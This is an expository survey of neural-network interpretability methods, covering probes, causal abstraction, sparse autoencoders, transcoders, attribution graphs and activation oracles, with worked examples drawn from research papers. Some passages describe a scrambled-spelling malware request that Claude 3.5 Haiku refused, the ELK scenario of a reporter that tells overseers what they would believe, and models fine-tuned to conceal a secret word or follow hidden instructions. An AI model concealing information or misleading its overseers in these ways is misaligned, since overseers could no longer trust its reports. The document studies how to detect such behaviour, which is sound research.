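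A weak probe can only underestimate the information in the activations, so a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues tested this on the language model BERT. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word, and their best probe reduced it to 0.23. BERT's activations therefore carry at least about 3.4 bits of information about a word's part of speech. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe learned the task, because extracting the information requires learning to predict the label.

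Pimentel and colleagues also dispute the use of control tasks. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise probes that do it well. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They guessed that the flexible probe was combining separate cues for plurals and for names, in which case the error came from the probe itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead because it makes fewer errors overall.

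A network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so the activations never hold more information about a property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations don't hold less either, because each set of activations identifies its sentence. Pimentel and colleagues think this condition almost always holds, because two long lists of real numbers are so unlikely to match exactly. A perfect probe would then get the same result from any such network, trained or not, so we would learn about language from the result but nothing about the network.

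Real probes fall well short of that. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations also identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for parts of speech was lower for BERT, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information in its activations. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

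The strongest probe estimates how much information about the property an ideal decoder could extract from the activations, while selectivity and message length are meant to measure how easily a limited decoder could extract it. Ease matters more for explanation, because the network's own later layers are also limited in what they can extract.

But a model may not use a property that is easy to read from its activations. Suppose a network computes the earlier target, 3·x1, using a hidden layer that copies x1 and x2 into two activations, followed by output weights of 3 and 0. A linear probe recovers x2 perfectly with a single weight, although x2 has no effect on the output. No probing score can reveal this, because the score is calculated without the output weights. We have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

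### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Causal abstraction does this systematically. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

For example, suppose a network takes three numbers and returns 3·(x + y) + z. The proposed algorithm first computes v = x + y, then triples v and adds z. The network's hidden layer has two activations:

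h1 = x + y + z

h2 = x + y − z

Its output is 2·h1 + h2. Neither activation equals v, but their average does, and half their difference is z. So we can use the alignment map

φ(h1, h2) = ((h1 + h2)/2, (h1 − h2)/2) = (v, z)

The map can be undone, since h1 = v + z and h2 = v − z. This allows an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, replace the base run's v with the source's, convert back to activations, and run the rest of the network.

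| Run | Input (x, y, z) | (h1, h2) | (v, z) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 2, 4) | (7, −1) | (3, 4) | 13 |
| Source | (5, 1, 2) | (8, 4) | (6, 2) | 20 |
| Base with the source's v | – | (10, 2) | (6, 4) | 22 |

When we make the same swap in the algorithm, it also gives 3·6 + 4 = 22. Copying a single activation from the source would not have worked, since copying only h1 gives 15 and copying only h2 gives 18.

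Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base-source test pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Here it is 100%.

The test can also reject an algorithm that has perfect fidelity. Suppose someone proposes that the network computes u = 3x + z and then adds 3y, which gives the right output for every input. The source (5, 1, 2) has u = 17. With that value swapped in, the algorithm returns 23 for the base (1, 2, 4) and 20 for the base (2, 1, 4). But both bases produce the hidden activations (7, −1), so the network must give them the same output after the swap, and no alignment map can make the algorithm fit.

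In a large network, nobody can find φ by looking at the weights. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains the map instead. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The researcher fixes the algorithm and decides how many of the map's output coordinates will stand for each variable. The network's weights stay frozen. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the right output after a swap, and gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network more likely to produce it:

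loss = −Σ log p(algorithm's output | base input, swapped activations)

This method also fits a map, but it runs the network to calculate the loss. The swapped activations pass through the network's later layers, so a map that those layers don't respond to gets a high loss. The original version also restricts φ to rotations and reflections of the activations, which can choose new axes but cannot stretch or bend the activation space.

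### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

It matters a great deal what maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without limits on φ, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
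- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The map φ can work roughly like a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so φ can identify the input from them, write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate and store everything else in the others. A swap then combines the variable's value from the source with the other coordinates from the base. To continue the run, we have to turn that combination back into activations, and the map can send it to activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, so in effect the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

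A flexible map failed to match the rival algorithm in the example only because two different inputs had the same hidden activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, this almost never happens in transformers with random starting weights. Pimentel and colleagues also relied on different inputs having different activations in BERT, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers. When the activations preserve the entire input, a strong enough probe can read any property of the input from them, and a flexible enough map can match them to any algorithm.

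The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments with trained maps, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They began with a small network that takes two pairs of items and checks whether both pairs match or neither does. One proposed algorithm tests each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply at the network's third layer, which suggests that the two intermediate results are no longer available there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

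They then tested language models from the Pythia family. In the task, a model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second clause begins with the first or the second of the two names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, so this result is separate evidence that a map can supply the ability to solve it.

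Flexible maps sometimes failed. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four items into a variable before doing anything else, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the network's activations seem to contain that item.

One objection is that a lookup table should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the construction in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. The map's perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on unfamiliar names is an independent check of the kind described in the first section, because a map that fits well can still fail it. But it checks only the map, and doesn't show which algorithm the network runs.

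We could also allow only linear maps. For the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. That makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes beat the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task as well. They also cite evidence that networks store some things non-linearly, such as work suggesting that language models represent numbers along a helix. The dilemma in their title is that restricting the map may hide real structure, while relaxing it makes the result uninformative, and they know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict it.

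The dispute over fitted maps closely resembles the one over probes, and some of the same remedies apply. Sutter and colleagues report that Arora and others have already used control tasks with causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps and limits how much the maps can amplify their inputs. The paper also points out that the maps between two models are not unique, so finding one that works doesn't rule out others.

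### Swaps that work through the wrong pathway

Even a linear map can pass the test for the wrong reason. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen, now usually called the subspace illusion. For example, a network could have three activations, h1, h2 and h3, and a feature f that is either −1 or 1. Both h1 and h3 equal f, while h2 is zero for every ordinary input. The output is h3 + 2·h2, so h1 does not affect it.

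Now suppose a researcher believes that the sum h1 + h2 represents f. To swap the sum, we replace the base's value with the source's and split the change equally between h1 and h2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, f = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source, f = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output changes from −1 to 1, as it should if the sum carried f. The reverse swap also works, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But the researcher is wrong to conclude that the sum carries f. The swap took information from h1, which has no effect on the output, and used it to activate h2, which is normally inactive. The activation that carries f to the output, h3, did not change.

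Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it uses directions the network ignores. In the three-number network, for example, the output is 2·h1 + h2, so adding (1, −2) to the activations does not change it. The correct swap moved the activations from (7, −1) to (10, 2), a change of (3, 3), which equals 1.8·(2, 1) − 0.6·(1, −2). Part of the correct change therefore lies in an ignored direction, because the direction that stores v is not parallel to (2, 1), the direction that determines the output. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluations and that they depend on the definition of causality.

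The reply shows that an explanation isn't necessarily wrong just because it involves an ignored direction. The explanation in the table is still wrong, though, because we can set h1 and h2 to zero for every ordinary input without changing any output, which would be impossible if they carried the feature to the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, a follow-up by the same four researchers and four others, show that the problem can arise even when neither direction is ignored or silent. One direction must separate the inputs by some feature, and another must be able to steer the output. If both separations are clean enough, some invertible linear map joins the two directions, even when the network never connects them. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

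To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that English does not have, in which the verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They looked for this rule in a Pythia model that handles ordinary agreement well. When they used a rotation to locate the supposed variable, swapping it between a "man" sentence and a "woman" sentence had some effect on the verb, but not consistently. When they followed the rotation with a linear adjustment of only two coordinates, the method worked well, and the swap changed the verb the model favoured.

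Nobody would seriously propose this rule, so the result does no harm by itself. The other main experiment used an algorithm that researchers had proposed. To add two-digit numbers, it records whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, carries one to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of these additions right. Earlier attempts to align the carry variable using a rotation had failed, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

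Sutter and colleagues suspected that this success was spurious. To test this, they moved inputs to points all over the plane that the map had found. For genuine agreement between a plural subject and its verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. For the carry variable, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane and the outputs changed along the other, so the ordinary difference between a sum with a carry and one without was not in the direction that changed the answer. They could also use the carry variable to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do.

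A natural safeguard is to check whether the swapped activations resemble any that the network produces by itself. This would expose the swap in the table above, since h2 is otherwise never 1. The check is less reliable here because the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, so a swap may produce activations similar to ones that occur for other reasons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

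Sutter and colleagues therefore also removed the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry. If all digits are equally common, 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry, so a model that lost this information should make many mistakes. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and it stayed at about 99.1% when they removed random pairs of dimensions instead. They call this strong evidence that the model does not rely on these dimensions to add, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

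## Learned replacements for parts of a network

Before fitting a probe or an alignment map, a researcher has to supply a hypothesis in the form of labels or an algorithm. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small networks that researchers train on a target's activations alone, hoping that their units will mean something recognisable. Researchers can also replace parts of the target with transcoders and study the resulting replacement model.

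The target's neurons, the individual units of its layers, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap without much confusion as long as few concepts are present at once. Researchers call these directions features.

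A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|

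The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries (TopK). For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, a typical SAE turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 possible features, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for.

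Nothing in this loss depends on what the target does with x. Apart from the demand for sparsity, an SAE is a free-fitting learner.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

One test of such a method is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then scored 100 features from each SAE by having a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to judge whether the right words had been marked in other texts.

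The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower for the smaller ones. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect some failures.

A random network can have readable features because random weights still give the same word similar activations each time it appears. A feature can therefore respond to that word alone, which makes it very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract things, but not in random networks. So the SAEs did find something different in the trained networks, which the standard score did not reflect.

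Heap and colleagues also suggest that the SAEs may describe the random networks correctly, since passing on the structure of a text is a simple computation. That seems fair. Probes also predict parts of speech accurately from ELMo layers with random weights. But it means a feature can be readable without reflecting anything the target learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of the three found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think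 TopK's hard limit on active features left training less room to find an alternative solution.

They then made some directions much more common than others, as in real networks. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a single feature could predict a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. A successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language it gives for Parisians as French.

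I'm less impressed by this comparison than by the artificial one, because the directions could move further from their starting points than "near" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can satisfy this and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some useful feature perpendicular to its starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 would reflect a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance accounted for dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score dropped from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. Only the concept test showed no difference, with 0.70 for both versions at one setting, but with tens of thousands of features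 to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not reject SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

### From representation to computation

An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder receives the input to some part of the target and predicts that part's output. The part is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the step in each transformer layer that processes every position of the text separately, after attention has moved information between positions. The loss is nearly the same as before:

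loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output, which it computes from x in the same two steps as an SAE.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this small change is useful. Suppose one SAE describes the activations before an MLP and another describes those after it. Interventions on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. They would not show whether English surnames do the same in other texts, because the effect passes through a great many neurons and changes with the input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position is

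zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the output and eⱼ is the direction that feature j responds to. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product dᵢ · eⱼ comes from the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. The features are also about as readable as an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each without knowing which was which, and found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

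The formula describes the transcoders, though, and it describes the target only if the two work alike. Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed in the move from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are readable and add up to the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain, even if they are awkward for studying what the network does next. A transcoder models a computation, and it can have readable features and low error while getting from input to output in a different way than the target does.

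Training a replacement to reproduce a computation can also help, because it rules out some wrong answers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network in which each MLP unit added a known direction to the output. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for an SAE. The transcoder was clearly closer, but still some way from an exact match, which would score 1.

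### The absolute-value example

Olah built a toy model to show how a transcoder can go wrong. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the target's own units almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], turn up repeatedly, in about 5% of the data. To handle p correctly, the target's mechanism needs three active units, one for each 1. The sparsity penalty makes it cheaper to use a single feature that responds to p and outputs p. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, and it has the form p·ReLU(λp·x − b), where λ is now a scale and b an offset. If we choose λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs [1, 1, 1, 0, …], which is exactly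 right. But it goes wrong as soon as the input moves away from p:

| First three inputs | Target | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

In the second row, only the first input has changed, but all three outputs fall.

Olah's trained transcoder had a feature of this kind. It also had a separate feature for each of the first three numbers, but training had tilted these so that they were inactive at p. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

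The transcoder has memorised something that the target did not. Real networks do memorise some of their data, and a datapoint feature would then be correct, so finding one in a transcoder does not show whether the target memorised that datapoint too. Matching the target step by step, as in Olah's sorting example, makes it harder for a replacement to use a different mechanism, but the transcoder did so even though the toy model has only one layer.

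### Matching the slopes

The two mechanisms agree at p but respond differently to small changes, so Olah's proposed remedy is to compare the responses. A function's Jacobian, J, is the table of its slopes, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. At p, the target and the datapoint feature have these slopes for the first three numbers:

| | Target: x1, x2, x3 | Datapoint feature: x1, x2, x3 |
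|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here six entries differ by 1, so the sum is 6.

A real MLP has thousands of inputs and outputs, and calculating every slope for every training example would cost far too much. But there is a cheap estimate. We pick a random direction v, work out how fast each function's output changes as the input moves along v, and square the difference:

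‖J_MLP·v − J_TC·v‖²

With suitable random directions, the average of this over many draws equals the full sum, up to a constant. In the example, let each entry of v be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The result is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 12/4 + 3·4/4 = 6. Each draw takes little extra calculation because it doesn't require writing out either table.

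When Olah added this term, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly tilted.

However, training can get around the new term. A feature can have large weights, and so a large slope, but an offset that keeps it barely active. For example, ReLU(10·x1 − 9.99) has a slope of 10 at x1 = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. Such a feature can correct the slopes while adding almost nothing to a sparsity penalty based on the size of activations. Olah reduced the problem with a penalty closer to a count of active features, and suggests that penalising each feature's contribution to the slopes might also help.

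An exact match between the transcoder's slopes and the target's may not be desirable. If the target stores one feature across ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects its slopes to contain one strong pattern for the feature and nine weak ones for the other things. The weak patterns are a side effect of sharing neurons, and a transcoder that copied them would be harder to read and no more informative. The transcoder's slopes should therefore be close to the target's, but nobody knows how close.

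Olah asks readers to have low confidence in these claims and to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The toy model shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful in this way, but not how often that happens in practice.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some evidence from real language models by comparing slopes for six published transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, cosine similarity to the target's slopes was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse selection of the target's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' match came from features that closely copied single neurons. For those layers, an analyst who cares about faithfulness might do better to select neurons from the target itself than to use a transcoder.

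*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) constrains the training differently, with a "bridging loss". It feeds activations from each model, the replacement and the target, into the other's remaining layers and penalises any change in the final output. This ties the replacement to the target much more tightly than output matching alone. But the loss compares only values, not slopes, so the datapoint feature above would still have zero loss at p.

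### Features that skip steps

A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, working at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of every later one. If aˡ lists the feature activations at layer l, the predicted output of the MLP at layer m is

ŷᵐ = Σ W_dec^(l→m)·aˡ, summed over all layers l up to m

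Cross-layer transcoders are trained with one loss for all layers and are meant for features that a network repeats or strengthens over many layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer in the target network, as they do in the per-layer version.

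*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, tests this on a network whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

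The second layer combines them with one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0, so i is also 0.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs perfectly. In the per-layer version, a second-layer feature was active exactly when the answer was yes, as in the target. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer version never used its second layer. Its first layer had become a lookup table, in which four features each recognised one of the four inputs whose answer was yes and wrote the results for both layers directly.

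For example, the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. When it is active, it can set e, g and i to 1 by itself. If we set e to zero before the second layer runs, i drops to 0 in the target but stays at 1 in the replacement, where it no longer depends on e.

The loss favors such shortcuts because, once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output directions. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 4. TopK designs count only active features, so writing to extra layers adds nothing to the count.

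The paper also looks for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer explanations traced nearly all of an output to features in the first two layers.

The two methods can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, with early features for particular words leading almost directly to the answer. The per-layer version also contained general features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs, and these had no counterpart in the cross-layer version. When the researchers suppressed these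 features, Gemma was more likely to produce "selling" than "sell", and a similar intervention worked on a licence they had made up.

That is decent evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verbs in a list, and that the cross-layer transcoder left it out. It is weaker evidence about the cross-layer design, because the two Gemma transcoders came from different groups and other differences in training could matter. The researchers cautioned that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer account of the licence could be right, and the per-layer account could include intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't use. They also noted that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for a realistic number. They suggested penalising each layer's outgoing directions separately, or limiting how many layers a feature can reach, but had not tested either systematically.

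### Checking the replacement against the original

Ameisen and colleagues require more than a good fit. Their method, circuit tracing, ties the replacement model to the target in three ways. The cross-layer transcoder has to match the target's MLP output at every layer, the method tracks the transcoder's errors, and the researchers test the resulting hypotheses by intervening on the target itself.

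Run by itself, the replacement model does not match the target very closely. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next word-piece matched the target's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the target was very confident or wrong. Small errors in early layers give later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the errors build up.

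So for each prompt they make a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the target's MLP output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the target computed. The outputs then match exactly, but they do so by construction, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism. Similarly, adding 3 to the formula 3·x2 from the first section makes it correct at (1, 0), but it still mispredicts what happens when x2 changes.

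An attribution graph is built from the local model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and the lines between them show how much each node directly adds to another. A full graph can have millions of lines, so it is pruned, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

Error terms are useful because they show where the explanation is incomplete. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and it refused, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. An ordinary surrogate would still have given an answer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that, in a newer design, features accounted for 0.617 of the influence on one measure and 0.902 on a more lenient one, with error terms making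 up the rest. These scores measure only how much of the graph runs through features, so a datapoint feature, which has no error at p, would score very well.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also limits what the graph can explain. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in attention.

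Interventions are the real test of faithfulness. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku shows one pathway that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as it would from adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

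Some successful interventions are not evidence for a graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the chance of some word. With attention fixed, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because the experiment adds up nearly the same weights that produced the line from A to B. Only the effects on C and the word test the graph. The researchers also usually changed groups of features together and reported the layer where the effect was largest, which makes agreement easier to find.

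Their broader measurements are therefore more informative than the individual successes. For 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects in exactly the right order. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8. Over more layers, the two models' responses diverged, and the sizes of the changes became much less accurate than their directions. Larger transcoders fitted the activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

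## Language models trained to describe internal activations

A transcoder or sparse autoencoder returns numbered features, and someone has to work out what each one represents. A verbalizer skips that step by describing an activation in ordinary language, which makes it much easier to use. But a verbalizer is also a language model, so it can use what it learned in training to write a plausible description with little information from the activation.

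ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets out the underlying problem with a story. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. They want to train a "reporter", a second model that takes in the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training requires questions with known answers, so they use situations they can judge for themselves.

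Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these questions. A translator finds where the guard represents the diamond's location and puts that into English. A predictor works out what the camera shows and gives the answer a person watching would believe.

| Situation | Translator | Predictor | Answer people would supply for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | There | There | There |
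| Diamond stolen in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, picture of it held in front of the camera | Gone | There | There |

The first two situations cannot distinguish the reporters, just as data with x1 = x2 could not distinguish 3·x1 from 3·x2. The third could, but people would label it wrongly, so if they included it in the training data, the predictor would score better than the translator.

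A verbalizer can have this problem without imitating a human viewer. It can recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge. If the text mentions Japan and the question is about currency, "yen" is correct whether the verbalizer decoded it from the target's activations or produced it from its own knowledge.

### Activation oracles

The most direct way to build a reporter is to train it on questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with four language models. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholders, and at each placeholder the method adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

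h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable size.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target was told to behave in some way, such as like a pirate, and the questions were about that behaviour. The second kind were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was favourable, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 word-pieces that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. In all three, the right answer comes from text that the researchers already have, so an oracle could do well by recovering that text.

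Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on tasks where the answer was not in the text. In one test, they used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so neither its training data nor the prompt contained the secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, in which a model followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

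These results are hard to explain unless the oracle uses information from the activations, but it still gets the secret word wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when they have little basis for doing so.

### Taking the activations away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked how much a verbalizer's success depends on the target model. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and answers. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a copy of the model with no further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the forerunner of activation oracles, which fine-tunes the copy on questions and answers.

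Earlier papers scored both methods on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received the question and the original text but no activations.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

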